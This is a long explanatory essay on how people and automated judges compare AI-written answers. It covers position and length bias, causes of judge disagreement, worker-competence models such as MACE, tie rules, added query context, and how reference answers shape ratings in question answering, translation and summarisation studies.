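An answer can also gain votes from its position. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Excluding the remaining pairs, where preferences averaged out to roughly zero, the second answer won 53% of the time. The collection had about 9,000 pairs at this stage, so the gap is too large to be chance.

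This may not be an effect of order, however, because stronger models may have written the second answer more often, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The annotators also rated each answer's helpfulness separately, and they rated the second answer higher in 39.3% of pairs and the first higher in 33.9%, as we would expect if the second answers were slightly better. But they gave these ratings with both answers in front of them, so order could have affected the ratings too. Most of the gap came from pairs where one answer was only "slightly better", which is where we would expect to see either effect.

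Other evidence on order is mixed. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported a bias towards the left-hand answer, but only in a new kind of vote, which interrupts an ordinary chat to show the user two answers. Arena now corrects for it in the regression. CrowdRAG-25, a collection of crowdworkers' judgments, shows no order effect.

Krishna and colleagues randomised the order of the two answers, which keeps any order effect from favouring one system. Individual verdicts are still somewhat noisy, because a nearly indifferent judge may pick whichever answer comes second. To measure the order effect, researchers need to show the same pairs in both orders.

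### When is a preference for length a bias?

The order of two answers clearly shouldn't affect which one a person prefers, but it is harder to say whether length should. Suppose someone asks whether blood thinners dissolve clots, and one answer is just "No." A second answer adds that they stop a clot from growing while the body breaks it down. A third surrounds the "No" with a restatement of the question, praise for it and a wish for the reader's good health. The second and third answers could be equally long, but only the second gives the reader more information than the first.

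An adjustment for length treats longer answers alike, whether or not the extra text is useful. If a model wins votes because it includes explanations that its rivals leave out, the regression will attribute some of those votes to length and lower the model's score. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of an answer to a reasoning question that shows its steps, which makes it both longer and better. An adjusted ranking estimates how models would compare if their answers were equally long and similarly formatted, but users read the answers that the models actually write.

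Some evidence suggests that people value what the extra words contain. In Search Arena, length affected choices less than half as much on questions asking for a single fact as it did across the whole collection (0.156 against 0.334). If people liked length for its own sake, it should have helped just as much on those questions. But a single fact is also easier to check, so users may have relied less on length as a sign of quality. The experts in Xu and colleagues' study also chose the longer answer 68% of the time. They were better able than most judges to tell padding from content, though they may also have been biased toward length.

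Other evidence points towards bias. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji put flaws into machine-written answers and showed them to crowdworkers, experts and language models. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A very short answer may leave out something important, but it is hard to see why a grammatical mistake should lower a rating more than a false claim.

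Researchers could separate the two explanations by editing the answers. They could take an accurate answer, add sentences with no new information, and randomly assign judges to compare either the original or the padded version with the same competing answer. If the padded version wins more often, the extra votes reflect bias. They could also replace a necessary explanation with padding of the same length. If that version wins less often than the original, judges are responding to the content. A subject expert would have to confirm that the padding adds no information and that the missing explanation matters.

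LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials on length and formatting. In August 2025, Arena stopped adjusting its search ranking for style by default while it studied why style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat.

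## What disagreement between judges means

Two judges who are shown the same pair of answers about blood thinners may pick different ones for several reasons. One judge may have clicked without reading. The answers may be about equally good, or one judge may value brevity and the other thoroughness. If the question doesn't say whether a patient or a nurse is asking, the judges may also imagine different readers.

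A single split vote looks the same in all four cases. With enough votes, each cause should leave its own pattern:

| Cause | Pattern in the votes | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Careless judges | The same few people disagree with everyone, and with their own earlier choices | Include pairs with one obviously bad answer, and repeat some pairs |
| Near-ties (pairs too close for a stable verdict) | The same pairs split every panel | Ask careful new judges, and see whether they split too |
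| Different priorities | Each judge is consistent, but favours a certain kind of answer | Compare each judge's choices with features such as length, and ask for reasons |
| Unstated needs | Judges split on questions that could come from several kinds of reader | Describe the reader, and see whether judges agree more about the same answers |

### A crowd compares 1,352 pairs

*The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate careless judges from near-ties. Its collection, CrowdRAG-25, contains answers to search queries. Freelancers from Upwork wrote half of them and GPT-4o wrote the other half, using the same instructions and the same 20 passages retrieved for each query. Each of the 65 topics in the judging study had six answers of about 250 words: a bulleted list, an essay and a news-style piece from people, and the same three formats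 from GPT-4o.

Six answers make 15 pairs per topic, or 975 in total. The researchers also showed 377 of these in reverse order, which brings the number to 1,352. They recruited 420 workers on Prolific, and five of them judged each pair. The workers said which answer:

- better answered the query
- was easier to follow
- had a more consistent style
- looked at more aspects of the topic
- went into more detail
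- was clearer about how different views fit together
- was better overall

They could give a neutral reply to every question except the last.

Nobody asked the workers which answer was more factually correct, because that would have meant comparing each answer closely with its sources. They would have had little time for this, since the average worker spent 100 seconds on a pair. Reading two answers takes about 83 seconds at the speed Gienapp and colleagues count as fast (120 words in 20 seconds), which leaves 17 seconds for seven questions.

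The researchers ranked the six answers to each topic with a version of the Bradley–Terry model and graded them from 6 (best) to 1. For overall quality, the generated answers averaged 4.2 and the human answers 2.8. Generated bulleted lists scored highest, at 4.9, and human news pieces lowest, at 2.5. The generated answers had a smaller lead on breadth and depth of coverage (3.9 to 3.1 on each), which could be due to chance. The human answers set a modest standard, since their writers earned $2.50 for about ten minutes' work and typically rated their own knowledge of the topic at 2 out of 5.

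Similarity to a good answer predicted these rankings poorly. Gienapp and colleagues took the best-ranked answer as the reference and used three metrics to rank the other five by their resemblance to it. The rank correlation with the workers' verdicts never exceeded 0.34, and for ROUGE-L on overall quality it was 0.26. The published figures imply that ROUGE-L correctly ordered even the best and worst of the remaining answers on only 42 of 65 topics. Part of the mismatch may come from the workers' rankings, because a ranking based on five hurried votes per pair contains errors that no metric could predict.

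GPT-4o did no better as a judge. When it answered one question at a time, its verdicts on overall quality were very consistent after the two answers were swapped (an alpha of 0.86) but hardly agreed with the crowd's (0.09).

The crowd's rankings are a useful standard only if the workers agreed with one another, and at first they barely did. The table shows their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha and averaged over the seven questions.

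| | All workers | Without the least competent quarter |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,352 pairs | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Without the near-ties | 0.27 | 0.48 |

In a pilot, workers rated 47 answers one at a time on four-point scales. Alpha was 0.21 after the same removal of workers, compared with 0.41 for choices between two answers, so choosing looks considerably more reliable than rating. This makes sense because a judge who picks the more detailed answer doesn't have to decide where "somewhat detailed" ends and "very detailed" begins. But the pilot was small, and agreement on ratings isn't quite the same quantity as agreement on choices.

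### How MACE estimates competence

To find the least competent workers, Gienapp and colleagues used MACE, a program that Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*. MACE needs no correct answers. It estimates them from the votes, together with how far to trust each worker, by assuming that votes arise in the following way:

1. Every pair has one correct verdict.
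2. Worker *j* tries on any given pair with probability θⱼ, which is the worker's competence.
3. A worker who tries always gives the correct verdict.
4. A worker who doesn't try ignores the pair and follows a habit, such as always clicking the first option or choosing at random.

If the correct verdict is *t*, the probability that worker *j* votes *v* is therefore

P(*v* | *t*) = θⱼ[*v* = *t*] + (1 − θⱼ)ξⱼ(*v*),

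where [*v* = *t*] is 1 if the vote is correct and 0 if it isn't, and ξⱼ(*v*) is how often the worker picks *v* when not trying.

Suppose three workers vote A, A and B. MACE starts by assuming that each worker tries half the time, and so votes correctly, and otherwise picks A or B at random. Each worker then has a 0.75 chance of voting correctly. If A is correct, the probability of these votes is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.141. If B is correct, it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.047. A is three times as likely as B, so MACE gives it a probability of 0.75.

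MACE then estimates the probability that each worker was trying. The worker who voted B can only have been trying if B is correct, and even then there is a one-in-three chance that the vote was a lucky guess. The probability is therefore 0.25 × 2/3 = 0.17 for this worker and 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.50 for each of the others. MACE averages these probabilities over all the pairs a worker judged to get a new θ, and updates the worker's habits in a similar way. It then recalculates the verdicts, giving more weight to workers with a high θ. Hovy and colleagues ran 50 rounds from each of 100 random starting points and kept the result that fitted the votes best.

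MACE works well when there is a correct answer. On three language tasks with expert answers, such as identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses, competence scores from the better version of MACE correlated at 0.90 or 0.91 with workers' true accuracy. But there may be no single correct verdict on two long answers. If most judges prefer thorough answers and one careful judge prefers short ones, the only explanation MACE allows for the dissent is that this judge often isn't trying.

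### What happens when the dissenters leave

Hovy and colleagues warn that removing the people who agree least will always raise agreement, even if their work was good. There is also no natural point to stop removing people until only one is left. MACE was meant to avoid this by weighting workers differently and discarding nobody. Gienapp and colleagues used the weights to decide the verdict on each pair, but they also removed the lowest-scoring workers and recalculated alpha on the remaining votes, so some of its rise from 0.19 to 0.41 was guaranteed.

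We can estimate how much of it could have come from removing people who were guessing. Suppose a quarter of the workers guessed and the rest agreed with one another at an alpha of *a*. If two workers judged the same pair, neither would be guessing about 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75). The rest of the time they would agree only at chance level, so the overall alpha would be about 0.56*a*. If the overall alpha is 0.19, *a* is about 0.34.

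This rough estimate is below 0.41, which suggests that the removed workers agreed with the others even less than they would have by guessing. Some may have had different standards, and others may have been unlucky, since the average worker judged only 16 pairs and a few unusual votes could lower a score sharply. A fairer test would estimate competence from half of each worker's pairs and measure agreement on the other half.

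Researchers usually delete the votes of known spammers, so they can rarely check whether such filters remove the right people. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, found two datasets that had kept these votes. In one, 123 people, including 19 known spammers, rated how harmful some language was. In the other, 207 crowdworkers, including 40 spammers, answered questions about their opinions and experiences. Fleisig and colleagues scored everyone with MACE and two other methods, then removed people in order, starting with the lowest scores.

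On the harm ratings, MACE identified spammers best when it removed no more than about 4% of the participants. On the survey, no method did better than removing nobody. Once the filters removed more than about 5%, the average answers moved away from those of the genuine participants. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and the few who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly.

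Gienapp and colleagues removed a quarter. Their workers weren't giving opinions about their own lives, so more of the disagreement may have been carelessness, and the 5% limit may not carry over. People who repeat one choice are also easier to catch in an A/B test, because if the answers are in random order, somebody who picks the left-hand one nearly every time can't be reading them. Random clicking is harder to distinguish from honest dissent without checks such as repeated pairs.

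### Pairs too close to call

Gienapp and colleagues counted a pair as a near-tie if, on at least four of the seven questions, no option got three of the five votes. This was true of 290 pairs, or 21%. When the options are A, B and neutral, five judges fail to reach a majority only when they split two, two and one. The question about overall quality had no neutral option, so five votes would always produce a majority, even if the judges chose at random. Asking only that question could not have identified any near-ties this way.

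Removing these pairs raised alpha from 0.41 to 0.48, but part of that increase was guaranteed because the pairs were defined by disagreement. Better evidence comes from three members of the research team, who judged 30 of the near-ties themselves. They hardly agreed either (an alpha of 0.03, compared with −0.07 for the crowd). Since they know the task well, the answers were probably too similar to have a clear winner. The team members chose the neutral option more often than the crowdworkers, who tended to avoid it and so turned small differences into opposite verdicts.

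Gienapp and colleagues also say that this check found no sign that the crowd as a whole had failed at the task. But the check can't rule out such a failure, because the team members looked only at pairs on which the crowd had not reached a clear verdict. The crowd might have been wrong on many of the other 1,062 pairs. In the summary ratings that Narayanan reanalysed, crowdworkers agreed well with one another but hardly at all with the experts. Nobody asked about factual correctness in CrowdRAG-25, so a clear, detailed but false answer could have won by a wide margin.

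### What tie rules do

In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (November 2026) had six colleagues, all volunteers, compare 120 pairs of model answers, with ties allowed. The researchers left out the volunteer who agreed least with the others and measured an alpha of 0.47 among the remaining five. In 63% of their disagreements, one volunteer called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, kappa averaged 0.68.

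The volunteers called a tie 23% of the time and apparently gave the same verdict 56% of the time. These figures imply that, in 100 comparisons between two volunteers' verdicts, both would pick the same winner in about 47 and both would call a tie in 9. One would call a tie and the other pick a winner in 28, and they would pick opposite winners in 16. How well they agree depends on the rule for ties:

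| Rule | Agreement | Expected from guessing | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only identical verdicts count | 56% | 35% | 0.32 |
| A tie against a winner gets half credit | 70% | 53% | 0.37 |
| A tie against a winner gets full credit | 84% | 70% | 0.46 |
| Leave out all comparisons with a tie | 75% | 50% | 0.49 |

Agreement on the same verdicts ranges from 56% to 84%, much as agreement among Hwang and colleagues' experts rose from 55.0% to 82.9% when ties got credit. Correcting for guessing narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

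The last kappa in the table is 0.49, although Casu and colleagues report 0.68 for the same situation. The difference seems to come from how they labelled the verdicts. For alpha, they recorded each verdict as the name of the preferred model, and they probably did the same for kappa. With six models, the formula puts chance agreement at about one sixth. But each pair offered only two models, so two people tossing coins would agree half the time and get a kappa of about 0.40. On another measure in the same paper, which uses the labels A, B and tie and gives half credit, each volunteer's agreement with the other four averages 0.34.

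Ties account for most of the disagreements, but the volunteers also disagreed about winners more than you would expect from 0.68. Casu and colleagues didn't ask them why they called ties. One person may say "tie" whenever the difference is small, while another picks a winner on the slightest advantage, so the two could see the same difference and still give different verdicts.

Forbidding ties doesn't remove the uncertainty. If the volunteers had tossed a coin whenever they wanted to call a tie, their raw agreement would have risen from 56% to about 66% because there would be fewer ways to disagree, but kappa would have stayed at about 0.31.

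### Coin tosses or a steady minority?

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (February 2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues forbade ties. Judges in their pilot had used ties mostly on borderline pairs, so the researchers made every judge choose and used the majority vote. Sixteen experts with at least a master's degree compared 5,651 pairs of research reports. Three experts judged each pair, and the instructions suggested spending 10 to 15 minutes on it.

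On average, any two of the three experts picked the same report 71.4% of the time (a kappa of 0.43), and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation, 0.48 for science and technology, 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. With forced choices in random order, these kappas correspond to raw agreement of about 75% in law and 67% in the arts. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to law being easier to verify and the arts being more subjective. That is plausible, but the legal reports in each pair may also have differed more in quality.

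The researchers had deliberately made the task hard. For each question, they discarded reports with evident factual errors or other serious flaws, then paired the two best remaining. This must have produced many near-ties. But they also reviewed batches with low agreement and had experts rejudge some low-confidence pairs, which may have raised the published figures.

An agreement rate of 71.4% fits two different situations. The experts might always agree on 43% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 57%. Or every pair might have a favourite that 83% of experts prefer. Three votes per pair can't distinguish these situations, because both would produce unanimous verdicts on 57% of the pairs. Five votes would help, because all five would agree on about 46% of pairs in the first situation and about 39% in the second.

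The distinction affects how we should judge automatic evaluators. Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model that learns from these votes, and their own model reaches 65.7%. The limit is right if the experts chose at random on the hard pairs, since no model can predict a random choice. But if every pair has a favourite, a model that always picked it would match the majority of three experts 92% of the time, and Lv and colleagues' model would have much more room to improve.

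### Judges who want different things

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that most disagreement between judges comes from reasonable differences in taste. The study used two collections of choices between chatbot responses: MultiPref, with four judges per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, judges disagreed about which response was better and at least one judge had more than a slight preference.

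In 11% of MultiPref's pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's, at least one judge considered the first response significantly better and at least one other considered the second significantly better. These pairs are hard to explain as near-ties, because careful judges who see almost no difference should rarely report a large one.

The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and noted the likely causes. A pair could have more than one.

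| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of the remaining causes involved a model refusing a request. When asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Preferring either response doesn't seem careless. The style-adjusted rankings in the previous section use a single length effect for all judges, so judges who prefer longer answers and judges who prefer shorter ones would partly cancel out.

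The percentages are rough because the researchers developed their categories on 100 examples from each collection and tested them on 50 more. A bigger problem is that they inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses. Most pairs of chatbot responses differ in length, including pairs on which everyone agrees. To show that length causes disagreement, they would need to find that the diverging pairs differ more in length than the others. They could also check whether the same judges chose the shorter response each time, which would be the clearest sign that those judges prioritize brevity.

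CrowdRAG-25 also contains weak evidence that judges have different priorities. Before any workers were removed, they agreed more on which answer covered more of the topic (an alpha of 0.28) than on which was better overall (0.17). People may see the same difference in coverage but disagree about how much it matters. However, only the overall question lacked a neutral option, which may also have contributed to the gap.

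If judges have different priorities, the majority's choice reflects only the majority's priorities. A system that wins 60% of its votes might be slightly better for everyone, or much better for 60% of people and worse for the rest. Researchers often lose the information needed to tell these cases apart. For example, the original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the samples with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to restore them.

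### Questions that leave out the reader

Judges can also disagree because they imagine different people asking the question. The best answer to "Is coffee good for you?" is different for somebody with high blood pressure, but the question doesn't mention the asker's health. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to classify 3,580 queries from five collections used to test language models. GPT-4o labelled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information. Three language models all labelled 1,881 of the queries as needing more context.

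The researchers supplied that context as invented follow-up questions and answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes". They then had people recruited on Prolific compare answers from three pairs of models, with 100 queries per pair and three judges per comparison. The table shows the average share of judges who gave the most common verdict.

| Models compared | No context | Context for judges only | Context for judges and models |
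|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |

Agreement rose every time, by 3 to 9 percentage points, but only the rise from 66.0% to 74.7% is too large to attribute to chance. This measure also makes agreement look better than it is. With only two options, at least two of three judges always match, so three people tossing coins would average 75%. If they also called a tie 15% of the time, they would average about 66%. Without context, the judges may have agreed only a little more than random guessers would.

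It is also unclear whether the context itself helped. Judges who received the context had to check each answer against every follow-up item before giving their overall preference, so they shared a checklist as well as an idea of the reader. Either would explain why they justified their choices by style and other surface features 5 to 7 percentage points less often. A better control would give other judges an equally long checklist without information about the reader.

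Malaviya and colleagues also report that context can reverse which model wins. Without it, people preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%, with the rest ties. When only the judges received the context, Gemini still won, by 51% to 41%. GPT-4o won, by 53% to 33%, only when the models had the context too and wrote new answers. The comparison of Gemma and Jamba followed the same pattern. The reversals among human judges therefore seem to show that some models are better at using context, not that the original verdicts were arbitrary. Some of the LLM judges' verdicts, however, reversed even when the answers stayed the same.

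Gienapp and colleagues had run into the same problem with their search queries. They left out two questions about clarity because the answers depend on what the user needs, which the queries didn't specify. They could have invented a reader to ask them about, but the verdicts would then apply only to that reader. Even if every judge agreed that an answer about coffee suited someone with high blood pressure, it might needlessly alarm everyone else.

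## What happens when judges are shown a reference answer

In Malaviya and colleagues' experiment, judges agreed more often once they all had the same description of the person asking. A reference answer also gives judges shared information, and researchers use it for two purposes. It can be a calibrating example, a piece of human writing shown beside the text being rated to remind judges what competent work looks like. It can also be an answer key, which lists what a good answer has to contain. An answer key needs to be correct and complete, while a calibrating example only needs to be typical of decent human writing.

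### A human story beside the machine's

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) tested the calibrating example on short stories in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*. They took 200 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, each with a story written by a person. They then trained GPT-2, an early language model, further on stories from the forum and had it write its own story for each prompt. They cut all the stories to 150 words or fewer.

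Three crowdworkers rated each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. The workers were all in English-speaking countries and had at least 1,000 approved tasks. In one set of experiments, workers saw one story at a time, and each group saw either only human stories or only machine stories. In another, workers saw the human and machine stories for a prompt together and rated both. No worker took part in more than one experiment. Three English teachers also rated all the stories, one at a time.

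The researchers ran the human-only experiment on three different days, so the first row of the table gives a range.

| | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, human stories alone | 3.86–4.00 | 3.92–4.11 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.37–3.73 |
| Workers, machine stories alone | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Workers, human stories in pairs | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Workers, machine stories in pairs | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
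| Teachers, human stories | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers, machine stories | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

When workers saw one story at a time, they rated the machine's stories about the same as the human ones. On relevance, the gap was between 0.02 and 0.27 points, depending on the day. It grew to 0.79 when they saw the stories in pairs, and the teachers' gap was 1.28. The workers' relevance ratings for the human stories barely changed, but their ratings for the machine's stories fell from 3.44 to 2.70.

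Oddly, the workers needed a human story to notice that GPT-2's stories often wandered from the prompt within a few lines, even though the prompt was on the screen. The teachers said that relevance was the easiest quality to judge in these stories. Karpinska and colleagues suspect that people who see only incoherent stories become more generous. Some workers also can't have read very carefully, since on average 42% of the ratings came from people who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story and its four questions. Seeing a human story that follows the prompt makes it obvious that the other story doesn't, even to someone skimming.

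Seeing machine stories paired with human ones did not help workers agree about individual stories. Krippendorff's alpha for the machine stories was between −0.04 and 0.10 when they were rated in pairs, and between 0.02 and 0.11 when they were rated alone. The average ratings could still separate the two kinds of story because each average combines 600 ratings, which cancels out much of the noise. The human stories therefore helped workers see that GPT-2's stories were worse in general, but not which of them were worst.

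Some of the teachers' advantage over the workers may have come from calibration rather than expertise. The teachers rated the 200 human stories first and the machine's a week later, so by then they had a good idea of what a human story was like. The workers who rated only the machine's stories had seen no human ones. The teachers said they had needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale, had to adjust it for the second batch, and would have found it easier to see the two kinds side by side.

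Calibration matters more for ratings than for A/B tests. In an A/B test, the judge can already compare the two answers with each other, and if a human wrote one of them, it serves as the calibrating example. If both answers are machine-written and the judge sees a human answer as a third text, the judge may rate both more harshly. But if both ratings fall by the same amount, the choice between them stays the same. The human answer would matter mainly in tests that let judges say both answers are bad.

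### The reference as an answer key

In *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 1,618 questions and 7,323 comparisons in which judges used the reference as an answer key. Of the comparisons, 6,130 are in English and come from recent ELI5 questions, with the top-ranked forum answer as the reference. The other 1,193, in Chinese, come from practice papers for university entrance exams and from postgraduate entrance exams, with references by teachers and professors. Two people with a relevant background checked that each reference contained everything needed to answer the question, and the researchers dropped any that either checker objected to.

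The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality. Human answers had similar exam marks or similar numbers of upvotes, and the machine answers came from two models of about equal standing. Two of the ten annotators judged each pair independently, following the same steps:

1. Extract from the reference the key information needed to answer the question.
2. Check whether each answer makes similar statements.
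3. Choose the answer that covers more, or declare a tie.

A comparison took about seven minutes, and Cohen's kappa was about 0.65. The annotators received $2 for a question with four to six comparisons, so they earned roughly $3 to $4 an hour if the seven-minute figure is right.

Comparing this kappa with the 0.40 to 0.65 that Xu and colleagues' experts reached without a reference doesn't show how much the reference contributed, because the studies differed in other ways. They used different questions and answers. The annotators for *LFQA-E* could start only after reaching 90% consistency on 35 practice items, so they had already learned to apply the instructions in the same way. They also had to decide only which answer contained more of a given set of points, and could disregard the rest as unnecessary, whereas Xu and colleagues' experts had to decide for themselves how much an error, a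 missing point or a clumsy sentence should count. People will often agree on which answer contains more of the given points even if they would disagree about which answer they would rather read.

Three new judges with doctorates repeated the task to test how well people could reproduce the verdicts. In English, they matched the existing verdicts 83.3% of the time. ROUGE-1, which counts the single words shared by an answer and the reference, matched them 55.5% of the time, and picking at random would give 50% at best. The best automatic judge in English, a language model trained for evaluation, reached 66.8%. Across the two languages, GPT-5 averaged 62.5% and people averaged 79.9%.

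All the automatic judges also had the reference, so a missing reference doesn't explain their mistakes. Fan, Ling and colleagues examined the mistakes of two language models and found that the most common were failing to pick out the key points and failing to discount irrelevant or false details. The models also hardly ever called a tie. Even GPT-4o, the best at recognising ties, identified only 9.2% of the English pairs that people had judged equal.

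However, these percentages measure how closely a judge follows the reference answer, so a judge who ignored it and correctly preferred an answer with better points would score lower.

### Correct points that earn nothing

Suppose someone asks why the sea is salty. Answer A explains that rivers carry salts from rocks into the sea, and that evaporation takes away the water and leaves the salt. Answer B also mentions the rivers, then adds that hot vents in the sea floor release minerals and that some of the salt ends up in sediment, which stops the sea from getting saltier all the time. Everything in both answers is true. Now give the judges one of two references, each of which is also true:

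| Point | Reference 1 | Reference 2 | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers carry salts from rocks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaporation leaves the salt behind | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Vents in the sea floor add minerals | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sediment removes some of the salt | No | No | No | Yes |

With the first reference, A covers two points and B covers one, so A wins. With the second, B wins by the same margin. B makes three correct points and A makes two, but B's third point doesn't count under either reference. Judges who follow the steps carefully will agree perfectly with each other under either reference, but the winner will depend on which one the researchers happened to choose.

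Fan, Ling and colleagues illustrate their method with an example that has a similar problem. The question is why pain from kidney stones doesn't get worse when the patient drinks more. According to the reference answer, more fluid means more urine, which should push the stone out. One answer gives a rough version of this and wins. The other begins "It does" and then describes the writer's own hospital visits. The reason given for marking it down is that it is around the topic but offers no specific solution.

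Most of that answer may well be a digression, but its first two words dispute the question's premise. If the patient is right about the pain, that objection is the most important point in either answer. The reference accepts the premise, so a judge who looks only for the reference's key points has no reason to credit the objection. The ELI5 answer that corrected the jellyfish question's premise could lose in the same way to one that accepted it.

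A reference answer causes less trouble when the required points are fixed. An exam has a marking scheme, so a student who leaves out a required point has clearly made a mistake. Questions on ELI5 have no agreed list of required points.

### Do judges follow the wording of the reference?

Machine translation researchers have argued about this problem for years. Many judges of translations can't read the original language, so they compare the machine's translation with a human one. They might then mark down an acceptable translation just because the human translator chose different words.

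Fomicheva and Specia looked for this effect in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation* (2016), using 100 machine translations of Chinese news sentences. Four teams of professionals had translated the same sentences, giving four references for each. Twenty volunteers, all translators or people with a relevant degree, rated from 1 to 5 how much of the human translation's meaning the machine translation expressed. Each reference went to a different group of five volunteers. The table also gives the machine's BLEU score, which measures the phrases its translations share with the reference.

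| | Average human rating | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | 1.98 | 0.165 |
| Reference 2 | 2.34 | 0.137 |
| Reference 3 | 2.56 | 0.168 |
| Reference 4 | 2.74 | 0.106 |

Judges gave the machine translation "But all this is beyond the control of you" an average score of 3.4 when the reference was "But all this is beyond your control", but only 2.0 when it was the very differently worded "However, you cannot choose yourself". Judges who had the same reference also agreed with each other slightly more (a kappa of 0.197) than judges who had different ones (0.163). Fomicheva and Specia concluded that the reference strongly biases judges.

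A year later, Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, reanalysed the data and rejected that conclusion. They found several errors in how the earlier paper had estimated the uncertainty in its kappas, including drawing samples incorrectly and using only 50 of them. After they corrected these errors, the ranges for the two kappas overlapped, so the small gap between them was weak evidence of a real difference.

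Ma and colleagues' objection to the average ratings is less convincing. The highest and lowest group averages differ by 0.76 points. They argue that ordinary differences between people could account for this gap, because individual judges who saw the same reference differed by as much as 0.97. But each group average combines five people's ratings, so it should vary much less than individual ratings do. Given the spread within each group, we would expect four such averages to span only about 0.3 points. If the volunteers had joined the groups at random, chance would produce a gap of 0.76 in roughly one experiment in a hundred.

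So the choice of reference probably did affect the ratings, but it's doubtful that the judges were rewarding similar wording. The machine's translations got their highest human ratings with Reference 4, although they shared the least wording with it, as measured by BLEU. They got their lowest with Reference 1, which was much closer to them in wording. Fomicheva and Specia's explanation fits the sentence about control but not the averages. Fomicheva and Specia had picked the 100 sentences because the machine's wording was much closer to some references than to others, which should have made an effect of similar wording easier to find.

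Ma and colleagues then ran a better test. Professional translators, who saw the original text but no reference, corrected each of the 100 machine translations. They changed only what needed correcting, so a good translation would closely resemble its corrected version. Crowdworkers rated each machine translation against an ordinary reference, and it was also rated separately against its corrected version. Each score combined at least 15 judgments. If judges were penalising unfamiliar wording, many good translations would score well against the correction and badly against the reference.

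The paper reports no significant evidence of reference bias. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.885, and 0.854 in a repeat with 70 English-to-Spanish translations. By comparison, BLEU's correlation with the correction-based scores was 0.399 for the Chinese sentences and 0.588 for the Spanish ones.

These findings can be reconciled with the earlier averages because the crowdworkers' scores were standardised to adjust for how harsh each judge was overall. If a reference had made every judge stricter by the same amount, the adjustment would have removed the effect. A reference may therefore raise or lower ratings overall without much changing the ranking of the translations, and only the ranking matters when comparing systems.

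That is reassuring for translation, but long answers are harder because two good explanations of why the sea is salty can differ in content as well as wording. Ma and colleagues found one such case among the Spanish translations. For "A straightforward man", the machine's translation meant a simple man and the reference meant a sincere one. The researchers considered both correct, yet the machine's version scored badly against the reference. They reasonably treated this single case as an exception, but with long answers it would happen often.

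### Summaries judged with and without a reference

In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) studied summaries, which are closer to long answers. Crowdworkers from a single pool rated summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles from 1 to 5 in three ways. In one, they rated how much they liked a summary without seeing the article. In another, they read the article and rated how well the summary covered its important information. In the third, they saw the reference summary and rated how similar the summary's content was to it.

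For 12 systems that had learned to write summaries from examples, the correlation between the average scores with the article and with the reference was −0.247. With so few systems, that can't be told apart from zero, but two measures of the same quality should have a strongly positive correlation. The researchers also compared two of these systems, BART and BRIO, with T0 and GPT-3, which had no special training on these summaries:

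| | No article | With the article | With the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 |
| Reference summaries | 2.85 | 2.94 | – |

GPT-3 came first when workers had the article and last when they had the reference. The workers also rated the references below every system, which fits what Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues found about these bullet points. BRIO and BART had learned from thousands of such references which kinds of details the website's editors liked to include. GPT-3 had not, so it lost points for including different ones.

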